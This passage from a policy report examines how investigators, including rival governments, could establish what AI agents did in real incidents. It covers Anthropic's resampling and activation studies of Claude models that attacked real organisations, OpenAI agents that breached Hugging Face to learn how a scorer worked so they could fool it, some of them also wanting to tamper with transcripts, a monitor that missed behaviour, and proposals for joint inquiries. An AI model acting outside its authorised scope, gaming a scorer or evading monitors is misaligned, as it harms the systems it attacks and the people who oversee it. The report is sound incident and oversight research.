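Researchers also cut the transcript off at many points, inserted a question from a human, and sampled the model's answers. Just after Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package, it acknowledged in about 88 percent of its answers that its actions might affect real systems. That share fell to about 15 percent by action 250 and was near zero when the model published the package around action 1,400. Because the answers come from re-runs, they are at best indirect evidence of why the model acted as it did during the incident.

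The models' answers also depended on how the researchers asked. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13 percent of answers to an ordinary question, but in 27 percent when the researchers described the reply as a private note. When they asked why it was continuing despite a possible risk, it withdrew its admission in 56 percent of cases and stopped or limited its actions in only 7 percent. Opus 4.7 initially said it had authorisation in 75 percent of samples. Researchers then asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's live system, and the model conceded every time that it did not. A leading question like this may produce a confession whether or not the confession is accurate.

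### Changing the evidence

Resampling tests an explanation more directly. Researchers restart the model from a chosen point in the transcript, often with altered evidence, and count how often it still takes the same action. If the agent in the hospital case deleted the database only because it mistook the hospital for a test server, then adding clear signs that the hospital is real should make it delete the database less often.

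Such signs hardly changed what Mythos 5 did. Anthropic added evidence that the target was real, such as genuine certificate details, just before the model committed to publishing the package. The share of runs in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 percent. But it acted outside the test environment in about 45 percent of runs with or without the new evidence. This is probably the strongest evidence against the July reading, because it does not depend on the model's account of itself.

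When a blunter, one-line message stated that the host was live on the public internet, the model never published the package by its original route, although in 22 percent of runs it looked for a simulated way to do so. A reminder of which systems were in scope stopped the model 90 percent of the time if it came immediately before the next action, but only 40 percent if it came three turns earlier. Anthropic suspects that the model continued because of its own recent actions.

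In July, Anthropic had taken some comfort from the research model, its newest, because it stopped by itself when it recognised a real company. But when researchers resampled from that moment, the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5 percent of runs. If it had the same independent chance of stopping in every further ten actions, it would take about 130 actions for the chance that it had stopped to exceed 50 percent. If its decisions were strongly correlated, it might have continued indefinitely. Anthropic does not know which assumption is closer to the truth.

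Opus 4.7 had recognised that the company was real but assumed that it had permission to attack. In replays it engaged the company's system 69 percent of the time. Adding a registration record for a long-established business left the rate almost unchanged, at 67 percent. A banner prohibiting access reduced the rate to 23 percent, and nearly all of that engagement was only reading. An explicit ban from the operator reduced the rate to zero.

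These experiments have weaknesses too. Simulated tool results never match the original environment exactly, and a model that researchers restart in the middle of an attack may simply continue it. Language models also graded most of the outputs, so Anthropic trusts comparisons between conditions more than any single percentage.

### Examining the activations

Investigators need a model's weights to compute its activations. Anthropic interpreted activations with two tools. One translates them into a paragraph of text, and the other measures how closely they resemble the activations that usually come before a particular word.

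Mythos 5 explicitly described the environment as simulated in its reasoning at 234 actions. For 44 of them, or 19 percent, the translated activations indicated that the environment was real. With the other tool, researchers found signals for words such as "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6 percent of positions in sentences where the model described the environment as simulated, slightly more than the 8.2 percent in a matched sample.

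Anthropic considers these results inconclusive on their own. The translation tool sometimes produces false statements, and even an accurate translation can be ambiguous. Researchers found repeated signs of rationalisation in 103 of 2,430 answers in which Mythos 5 described its actions as harmless. One translation read "building a justification for continuing", but the model was writing an argument that its situation was simulated, so the translation may only describe that text. A rival government would also have to trust whoever built the tool.

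### Rebuilding the scenario

An incident may leave only one transcript, so Anthropic also built simulations of similar situations and ran them many times. In a broken capture-the-flag exercise, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 percent of runs, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in 31 and 33 percent. The absolute rates are probably too high, because the automated auditor that ran the exercise tried to provoke bad behaviour.

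In every harmful run, the model had written, correctly, that at least part of the situation was fake. A simulation of the hospital case would have the same problem. Investigators could use it to compare models or prompts, but not to establish precisely how an agent behaves in a real hospital's network.

Anthropic also recreated OpenAI's July breach in a simplified simulation. None of the eight ordinary Claude models it tested attacked the simulated Hugging Face. Researchers had deliberately trained a version of Opus 4.8 in environments that encouraged cheating, and that version attacked in 38 percent of runs. A rival institute could run a similar experiment using an open-weight model and published accounts of the breach. It would learn whether this kind of training can lead a model to make such attacks, but not whether such training caused OpenAI's breach.

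### What access each method needs

Outsiders can use most of these methods without holding the model's weights, because the operator can run the model on its own machines, or on sealed ones, and return the outputs.

| Method | What outsiders need | What the operator could distort |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the chain of thought | Transcripts | Which transcripts it hands over |
| Showing results to fresh copies | Transcripts and a way to query the model | Which model it runs |
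| Follow-up questions | The same, with the ability to insert questions mid-run | Which model it runs, or how it has trained the model to answer |
| Resampling | The same, with the ability to edit the transcript and simulate tools | Which model it runs, and the simulated tool results |
| Activation analysis | The weights, or an operator willing to run the analysis | The tool that interprets the activations |
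| Rebuilding the scenario | A way to query the model, and a description of the original test | The details of the copy |

Re-running the original log can help confirm that the operator is running the right model, but only if that model is still available. The outside reviewers of the July breach could not question or resample OpenAI's research model because the company had withdrawn it. Operators should keep a sealed copy of the model that investigators can run under supervision.

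### What the operator's search missed

Anthropic began searching its old tests on 23 July. The next day it found three incidents among 141,006 runs in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet. By 30 July it had contacted two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusions.

Anthropic relied on an AI agent to search the records so it could disclose quickly, but the agent missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. The company noticed the omission in August, while gathering transcripts for an outside review. The missed set contained the fourth incident, which dated from January.

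Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to cybersecurity. A first scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

Finding all four again is reassuring but not strong evidence that the second search was complete. A search that catches only half of such incidents would still find all four one time in 16, and Anthropic knew about these four when it designed the search. Claude was also reviewing transcripts written by Claude, and a Claude monitor had already overlooked most of Mythos 5's behaviour because of its chain of thought.

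Anthropic had disclosed the first three incidents voluntarily, so the missed set was probably an honest mistake. A government should therefore not rely on a rival's claim that it searched its logs and found nothing, even if it trusts the people who made the claim. The operator should explain how it chose the records, and outsiders should measure what the search misses. They could hide 60 invented escapes among the transcripts without telling the searchers which ones are invented. A search that misses 5 percent of such escapes would find all 60 less than one time in 20.

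Wijk and colleagues found another way to check whether the transcripts they reviewed at OpenAI were complete. They had about 285 transcripts on their second visit, and message tracing later showed that these covered only about 30 percent of the agents' activity. OpenAI supplied a much larger set for the third visit. The reviewers picked 100 messages at random from the agents' message board and tried to trace each to the transcript of the agent that wrote it. They found the exact action that produced 93 of the messages, and probably the right agent for six more.

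### The outside reviews

METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, took part in both inquiries. Two of its staff and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They had access to raw chains of thought and spoke with nine researchers in some depth. They and OpenAI agreed on seven questions for the review, which did not cover OpenAI's own investigation or the effectiveness of its safeguards. OpenAI could redact non-public information and limited the reviewers to publishing 30 snippets of raw reasoning. The reviewers took no fee but used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI.

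Hugging Face thought the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions, but Wijk and colleagues concluded that most mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could fool it. Of 100 agents that joined during the peak hour, 97 expressed an interest in the scorer, and this appeared to be the main motive for about 60 percent. Many wrote that the attack was out of scope, but their ethical doubts rarely changed what they did. At least 20 percent of the agents in the transcripts clearly expressed interest in tampering with their transcripts, apparently to deceive a scorer check that OpenAI was not using. The reviewers found little reasoning about hiding from humans, and they found no agent that tried to alert a human.

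The AI agents that did most of the reading ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models behind the attack. The reviewers found them adopting the viewpoint of the agents they were studying, and could not rule out deliberate deception. The reviewers also acknowledged that, in their judgement calls about drafting and redaction, they had considered the risk of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders again. One commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* thought the method would fail against more serious deception. Another pointed out that OpenAI had let the reviewers return twice when their access proved insufficient.

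METR negotiated broader terms for its inquiry into the four Claude incidents. Anthropic agreed to provide transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to let employees share confidential information. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks, and the two sides can extend it. METR does not appear to have published any findings on the incidents by early December 2026.

METR's other work for Anthropic shows how much the terms of outside review can vary. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal report, and Anthropic could veto publication, though it made no redactions. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, though METR could disclose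 that it had done so. METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved in an incident and study their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

### Tests a rival could accept

A rival government might accept an experiment it had helped to design, but it would have little reason to accept a review in which the party under review chooses the reviewers, the questions and the redactions. In the hospital case, the two sides could agree to restart the agent from points just before the deletion, in three versions of the situation: the original, one with more signs of a real hospital, and one with an explicit warning. They would fix the wording, the number of runs and the grading rules before seeing any results. Each side would choose half of the restart points, so that neither could limit the experiment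 to points that favoured it.

Investigators need enough runs to distinguish a real difference between two versions from chance. If the agent deletes the database about half the time, chance alone could easily produce a gap of 14 percentage points between two versions with 100 runs each. With 400 runs each, that gap shrinks to about 7 points.

Each side should then grade the same outputs separately, with its own software and human readers, and publish the cases where they disagree. This would show whether a result depended on one side's grader. It would not remove every dispute, since Anthropic's own researchers sometimes disagreed about what the evidence meant.

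The inquiry should also report what the agent did separately from why it did it. OpenAI divided the work roughly this way. According to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the security company CrowdStrike helped validate key findings, while METR and Redwood assessed the models' behaviour. If two governments later disagreed about the agent's reasoning, they could still rely on an agreed account of the damage.

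### Should a joint finding include motive?

Governments could leave motive out and limit their findings to the agent's actions, which would be quicker to establish and harder to dispute. Studying motive requires the most access to secrets, and Anthropic's two readings show how much the answer can change. If the incidents had involved a foreign ministry, the laboratory's government could have quoted the July reading and the ministry the September one, both in good faith.

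It would also be less useful for preventing the next incident. Anthropic believes that a properly sealed network would have prevented all four of its break-ins, and a company can seal a network without knowing why a model acted as it did. But OpenAI's agents escaped from an environment that was meant to be closed, so it also matters why they tried. Understanding causes can change how companies train their models. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5 and released the one without certain exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible, which it now calls a mistake. An experimental version with more such exercises had a median score of 2 for biased reasoning, on a scale where 1 is best and 10 worst, while the released model scored 4. The company still has not found a single root cause.

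Rivals can keep much of this benefit if they define motive carefully. Prompts and staff records can show whether a person ordered the attack, and a joint finding should cover this because the governments' response may depend on it. The finding should also report conditions that made the attack more likely, such as an impossible task or unclear limits, if both sides can reproduce the effect. Neither side should have to sign a statement about what the model believed. In the hospital case, the governments might agree that nobody ordered the deletion and that an explicit warning stopped the agent in most replays, but publish separate opinions on whether the agent recognised the hospital as real.

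## How would a joint inquiry run from first alarm to finding?

As of December 2026, no two rival governments have agreed to investigate an AI incident together. The channel that the United States and China announced in September covers messages only. Researchers have proposed several arrangements that would go further, but they disagree about how much rivals should try to find out together.

### What the proposals would let rivals establish

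The research institute IAPS has made two proposals. The first, by Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh, is a voluntary channel for technical facts that excludes attribution. The second, by Godek and Elmgren in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, is a broader standing dialogue that would agree on definitions, share information routinely, set up notification procedures, and hold consultations and reviews after an incident. It is modeled on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which American and Chinese officers meet to discuss safety at sea. In the hospital case, the ministry could ask for the laboratory's transcript at a post-incident review, but consultation alone would not entitle the ministry to it.

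*How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) makes a more modest proposal. Technical experts from both governments would meet regularly to compare ways of testing models and reducing risks, but would not negotiate. At least until trust has grown, MacCarthy and Schonander reject both the agreed limits on AI development favoured by the former American official Chris McGuire and the crisis mechanism with red lines favoured by the analyst Paul Triolo. The paper cites talks in Geneva in May 2024, where American technical experts met Chinese political officials and the discussion drifted towards politics and trade.

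Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* explains the failure differently. It describes the Geneva officials on both sides as generalists and argues that neither government had a body with both the technical skill and the authority to deal with the most capable models. If so, choosing better delegates will not be enough.

A short paper, *Proposing A Bilateral U.S.-China Frontier AI Incident Reporting System*, suggests that governments report within 48 hours if an AI system kills or seriously harms more than one person, causes more than $200,000 in losses, or disrupts critical infrastructure for over an hour. The nine-hour hospital outage would easily qualify. Developers from both countries would review the reports together. But reporting would be voluntary and confidential, so the review could not persuade a neutral country, which would not see it.

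*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) proposes eight criteria for deciding whether an incident needs an international response. The first two ask whether AI was a cause and whether an exclusion applies, such as one for military use. The third requires immediate escalation, even without confirmed harm, if a model has helped someone with a weapon of mass destruction, someone has stolen its weights, or its developer has lost control of it. The remaining criteria cover patterns of related incidents, severity, spread across borders, irreversible damage and near misses. In a trial on ten incidents, five were escalated, two led to a lesser alert, and three were discarded. One of the escalated incidents was a state-sponsored espionage campaign that used AI, a case Elmgren and Koh would keep out of their channel.

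Ortega (2025), in *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes requiring developers to notify an American government agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident. The agency could then compel them to provide logs, documents and access to the model, and to make safety improvements. In Ortega's hypothetical example, a criminal uses a model to write deceptive emails to an electricity grid's staff, and the agency obtains the complete log, including the chain of thought, about 20 days after the first report. The proposal covers only publicly deployed systems, so it would not have applied to the July breach of Hugging Face, which happened during a test.

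| Proposal | What it could establish in the hospital case | What it would leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Elmgren and Koh | That an outage occurred, and when | Who caused it |
| Godek and Elmgren | An agreed account, if both sides bring evidence | Anything that either side declines to share |
| MacCarthy and Schonander | Whether the two countries test their agents in similar ways | The events of that night |
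| *Proposing A Bilateral U.S.-China Frontier AI Incident Reporting System* | A confidential account of the failure | A finding that outsiders can check |
| Gomez and colleagues | Whether the case needs an international response | What the agent did |
| Ortega | The cause in detail, for the laboratory's own government | An account that the ministry has reason to believe |

### Who takes part when an aircraft crashes

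Countries already investigate air accidents together under *Annex 13* (2020), a set of rules from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency. The country where the accident happened runs the inquiry. The countries where the aircraft was registered, designed and built, and the operator's country, may each appoint an accredited representative. Airlines and manufacturers can propose advisers to help these representatives. The representatives may examine the wreckage, suggest questions for witnesses, see all the relevant evidence and take part in reading the flight recorders.

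Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB, 2025) lists the same rights and adds that representatives may comment on the draft report and ask for their comments to be appended to the published version. If a country's only connection to the crash is that its citizens died, its expert may visit the site and receive the final report, but may not see the draft or unpublished evidence. Joint inquiries are routine, and the AAIB sends people to between 50 and 100 foreign inquiries a year.

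These inquiries exist only to prevent accidents and must stay separate from any proceedings over blame. Investigators may not release cockpit voice recordings to the public. If a country lacks the equipment to read the recorders, Annex 13 recommends using another country's, considering both its quality and its location. If the country responsible for investigating fails to do so, a second country with a stake can ask to take over. If the second country receives no reply within 30 days, it should go ahead with the information available.

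The hospital case fits these rules awkwardly because the ministry has the damaged database, but the laboratory's transcript is in the rival's country. When an aircraft crashes on land, the country where it crashed usually has both the wreckage and the recorders.

The rules also work badly if the investigating country may have caused the accident. In March 2026, ICAO (2026) announced changes to address conflicts of interest. *Update from ICAO Accident Investigation Section* (Thormodsson) links the changes to recent accidents in which someone may have interfered with the aircraft. From 23 November 2028, the rules will suggest that a country with a conflict hand its inquiry to another state. *ICAO strengthens global framework for accident investigations, addresses conflicts of interest* (ATC News) reports that the country could also invite ICAO or other countries to observe. A ministry investigating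 damage to its own hospital would have a similar conflict, and so would the laboratory's government.

### The recorders from Korean Air Lines flight 007

On 1 September 1983, local time, a Soviet fighter shot down a South Korean airliner that had strayed over Soviet territory, killing all 269 people aboard. *The South Korean Passenger Aircraft Incident (1983)* (1992), a formerly secret Russian compilation of documents, records how quickly the two superpowers settled on rival accounts. President Reagan called the attack barbaric the next day. Within a week, the Soviet government was calling the flight a planned American intelligence operation. It told its embassy in Washington to say Moscow had further proof but would keep it secret.

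ICAO investigated that autumn but could not finish because it lacked important evidence, as South Korea's delegate later reminded ICAO's Council. Soviet divers had retrieved the flight recorders, and the Soviet Union recovered some of their data in 1983 but concealed the recorders. ICAO was left with several hypotheses about why the aircraft had strayed. In February 1984 its expert commission refused to endorse any of them, according to a letter in The New York Review of Books.

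Russia began to release the evidence in 1992, after the Soviet Union collapsed. According to The Moscow Times' *Koreans, Japanese Want More From KAL Data*, South Korean officials complained that they had received only a transcript of the last minutes of radio traffic. Later that year, they received a copy of the voice tape and the recorders' armoured containers, but not the original tapes. In December, Russia, South Korea, Japan and the United States jointly asked ICAO to complete its investigation.

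ICAO (1993) records that Russia handed over the original tapes in Paris on 8 January 1993, in front of representatives of the other three countries and the press. French specialists read the tapes under ICAO's authority, and ICAO reported that all four countries took an active part in the decoding. Investigators also examined the tapes physically, compared them with American, Japanese and Soviet recordings, and found no contradictions.

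The data showed that the aircraft had held a constant magnetic heading from soon after it left Anchorage until the attack, so accurately that only the autopilot could have done it. ICAO concluded that the crew had not noticed that the autopilot was failing to follow the planned route. This had been the first hypothesis in its 1983 report. Soviet commanders had assumed that the airliner was an American reconnaissance plane, and nobody had tried to reach its crew on the emergency radio frequency.

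ICAO's team discussed its findings with all four countries before reporting, and ran a flight simulation in Seoul at South Korea's request. On 14 June 1993, about five months after the handover, the Council declared the investigation complete and lifted the restrictions on the report. Investigators still could not work out how far the fighter pilot was from the airliner when he fired warning shots. They could not meet him either, and ICAO noted that Russia had supplied newspaper interviews with him instead.

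Four countries with a bitter history thus read one set of recorders together and accepted the result. But they had waited nearly ten years for a change of government in Moscow, and an AI inquiry would need a way to make progress without such a change.

### The hospital case when both sides take part

This illustrative procedure combines Annex 13, treaty deadlines and logging techniques that researchers have proposed or tested. No government has adopted it. It assumes that both countries joined the scheme before the incident, and that an incident centre in a neutral country is staffed day and night. The hospital network and the laboratory send hourly hashes of their logs to outside witnesses. A neutral organisation runs a recorder at the edge of the laboratory's network.

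| Step, and time after the alarm | Who acts | Who sees what | What follows from refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital's freeze and commitment, 1 hour | The hospital preserves its records and sends a hash of them | The centre sees only the hash | The hospital's records count as unprotected against later editing |
| Notice, 2 hours | The centre alerts every member laboratory | Laboratories see the time window and hashes of stolen credentials | If the centre fails to act, the ministry may send the notice itself |
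| Laboratories' freeze and commitment, 4 hours | Each laboratory preserves its records and sends a hash | The centre sees only the hashes | The centre tells all members who did not reply |
| Matching of logs, 24 hours | The centre compares credentials, addresses and times | Each side learns only which entries match | The centre relies on the neutral recorder |
| Confidential queries, 3 days | Each side asks a limited number of questions | The other side sees answers and proofs, not whole logs | The question stays open, and the side that refused cannot rely on its own answer |
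| Reading room, 7 days | Reviewers whom both sides accept read the transcript | Reviewers see everything, and the ministry sees a redacted copy | The laboratory's account of its instructions does not count as evidence |
| Re-execution, 10 days | A neutral institute re-runs the logged work on sealed machines | Both sides learn whether the outputs match | The transcript remains unverified |
| Duplicate analysis, 30 days | Each side's team analyses the same evidence | Neither team sees the other's draft | The report presents the remaining analysis as one side's view |
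| Finding, 45 days | The centre publishes the report | Everyone sees the findings and any dissent | Neither side can block publication |

Suppose the database fails at 02:14 UTC and a hospital engineer raises the alarm at 02:40. The hospital freezes its records and commits to them by 03:40. It does not yet know whether an AI agent was involved, so the centre sends a notice to every member laboratory at 04:40, accusing none of them. The notice contains a hash of an administrator's key that the intruder used. By 06:40 all the laboratories have committed to their own records without seeing the hospital's.

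That afternoon one laboratory finds the key among the credentials its agents handled. A private comparison of addresses then finds a rented server in both sides' logs. The neutral recorder shows traffic from the laboratory to this server between 01:50 and 02:31. The hospital's log contains 400 commands that night under the administrator's account, 380 of them from the same server in the same period. All 380 are in the laboratory's transcript, including the one that deleted part of the database.

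The ministry uses a confidential query to ask whether any of the laboratory's other agents contacted the server, and the laboratory proves that its committed records contain no such connection. When the laboratory asks about the other 20 commands, the hospital answers that a technician ran them from a workstation while trying to restore the database. One of those commands accidentally overwrote the newest backup.

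The reviewers read the agent's full instructions, which name three test servers and no hospital. The neutral institute re-runs everything the laboratory logged between 01:00 and 03:00, and the outputs match. The witnesses' hashes confirm that the log dates from that night. Two teams, one from each side, then answer the same list of questions. Each team gives the centre a hash of its answers before seeing the other team's, so neither can adjust its conclusions in response.

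The report grades each answer by rules that both governments accepted in advance. An answer is "established" if both teams reach it and records controlled by different parties support it. It is "probable" if both teams agree but the evidence comes from only one party, "disputed" if the teams disagree, and "open" if the necessary evidence is missing or a party has withheld it.

| Question | Answer | Grade |
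|---|---|---|
| Did the laboratory's agent delete part of the database? | Yes | Established |
| Did anyone order it to attack the hospital? | No | Probable, because the instructions and staff records are the laboratory's |
| Did the agent cause the whole nine-hour outage? | The ministry's team says yes, while the laboratory's team blames the lost backup for five of the hours | Disputed |
| Did the agent recognise the hospital as real? | The teams publish separate opinions | Not part of the joint finding |

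Nobody votes on these answers, because under majority rule the side with more allies on the panel would win, and if the report had to be unanimous, either side could block it. A government could still dispute everything, but it would have to publish its reasons, and a neutral reviewer would note whether its team had followed the agreed methods.

### The same night with the logs withheld

If the laboratory takes its lawyers' advice not to answer the notice, the centre tells the other members after four hours and continues with the evidence it has. Annex 13 recommends much the same when a country does not respond.

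The inquiry still has the hospital's committed records and the neutral recorder at the edge of the laboratory's network. It also needs the rented server's records, which a third country may hold. Annex 13 requires a country to supply relevant information if an aircraft used its facilities, and an AI agreement could impose the same duty on countries that host servers. With these records, the inquiry could establish that someone deleted the data through the rented server, and that a machine in the laboratory's network was connected to that server at the time.

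Without the laboratory's cooperation, an inquiry could not establish that an AI agent was responsible, because an employee or an outsider who had broken into the laboratory could have sent the same commands. It also could not determine which model acted or whether anyone ordered the attack. A laboratory that refuses to cooperate cannot use its own account of the agent's instructions as evidence, so one whose agent had acted outside its instructions would have a strong reason to cooperate.

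The refusal to share logs is also some evidence that the incident was a deliberate attack, and it is stronger evidence if innocent operators rarely refuse. Suppose a government had put the chance of a deliberate attack at 10 percent, and operators that ordered an attack withhold their logs 80 percent of the time. If other operators withhold theirs 20 percent of the time, the refusal should raise the government's estimate to about 31 percent. If other operators withhold theirs only 5 percent of the time, it should raise the estimate to 64 percent.

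The laboratory might release its logs years later, as Russia did with the recorders. Annex 13 requires investigators to reopen a closed inquiry if significant new evidence appears, and the centre could do the same. ICAO had to judge the Soviet tapes by their physical condition and by comparing them with other recordings. The centre could also check the laboratory's logs against the hourly hashes that witnesses received on the night of the incident.

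### Would rivals join?

Rival governments may never accept the whole procedure. Asia Society finds that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the American body with the most expertise in testing advanced models, depends on voluntary arrangements with companies, and that China has no equivalent body with clear authority. So neither country has an obvious agency to freeze a laboratory's logs within four hours.

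Kelly, Beall and Elmgren (2026) write in *Ahead of Beijing* that they returned from a visit to China believing there was a basis for structured talks on losing control of AI. Elmgren and Koh report that China's 2025 emergency response plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics. But neither government has offered to open its laboratories' logs to the other.

Rivals could adopt the procedure in parts. A laboratory can send hashes to foreign witnesses without a treaty, and the committed records could help clear it if a ministry blamed it for a botched software update. Two governments could also agree on only the first 24 hours, from the alarm to the matching of logs. They would then often know whose agent was involved, even if they never agreed on why it acted. Chatham House similarly argues for preparing specific crisis tools in advance, so that a response need not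 wait for a comprehensive treaty.

### Propaganda and cheating

Either government could quote the report selectively. The ministry might announce that the inquiry had established that there was an attack, and leave out the finding that probably nobody ordered it. The centre could make this harder by printing the answers, grades and dissents together in a one-page summary. It should also exclude claims based on evidence that one side will not share, such as the secret proof the Soviet government claimed to have in 1983.

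A report after 45 days may still come too late, since Washington and Moscow took only days to settle on their accounts of the airliner. The centre should publish a short bulletin once it has matched the logs. In the hospital case, the centre could name the operator but would have to say that it did not know the reason for the intrusion. A government determined to make an accusation could still do so, but other countries could compare the accusation with the bulletin.

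Operators may also try to stay below the threshold for an inquiry. Gomez and colleagues point out that under California's SB 53, the theft of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage, and the developer may never see that harm. An operator could also treat one campaign as many small incidents. EU financial rules address this by requiring firms to add up computer failures that share a cause. The hospital procedure avoids both problems because an unexplained intrusion is enough to start an inquiry, regardless of the amount of harm.

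A government could also claim that a test was military. Gomez and colleagues respect existing military exclusions in their criteria, and discarded a case of military targeting for this reason. Rivals are unlikely to give up that exclusion, so the inquiry could only record that a government had invoked it.

An accuser, such as a ministry, might also cheat by raising false alarms to find out which credentials a laboratory's agents have handled. The centre should accept a key only if the hospital's hashes from before the alarm show that the key was already in its records. The centre could also suspend a member that repeatedly sends frivolous alarms, a penalty the test-ban treaty provides for abusive inspection requests.

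### Non-members and open models

If the laboratory's country has not joined, there may be no neutral recorder and no hourly hashes. Investigators would have to rely on the hospital, the network carriers and whichever country hosted the rented server. Under Annex 13, a country that provides information, facilities or experts on request may appoint its own representative to the inquiry. A country that hosts many servers might hand over records to gain that right.

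If someone ran an open-weight model on a rented machine, the report might have to conclude that the operator was unknown. Governments are unlikely to solve this by restricting open models. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that almost all of China's models are open and that the American government promotes its own open models. They warn against using safety talks to press China on open models.

These are serious gaps, but an inquiry with only a few members could still be useful. The best-documented escapes of 2026 came from tests of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, so an agreement that included both companies would have covered those escapes.

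### Rehearsals on harmless incidents

Rivals could practise a joint inquiry before they agree on anything else. Elmgren and Koh want routine exchanges on their channel, and these could include exercises. Gomez and Machado, in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response*, recommend walking through realistic incidents on paper, which can reveal thresholds that nobody could apply under time pressure. A rehearsal would also fit the modest technical exchange that MacCarthy and Schonander propose, since it requires no concessions.

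The first rehearsals could be limited to the notice, the commitments and the matching of logs. Each side would run a publicly available model against the servers of an imaginary hospital with invented patients. Later rehearsals should include cheating. A referee could secretly tell one team to withhold a log, change a timestamp or accuse the wrong laboratory. The referee would know what really happened, so the organisers could count how often the inquiry labels a false answer "established".

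They would need many rehearsals to trust that count. If ten rehearsals produced no such error, the true error rate could still be as high as 26 percent, at 95 percent confidence. After 60 without an error, the upper limit would fall to about 5 percent. Most rehearsals would therefore have to be small and largely automated, with a few full-length ones in which officials practise telephoning each other at night.
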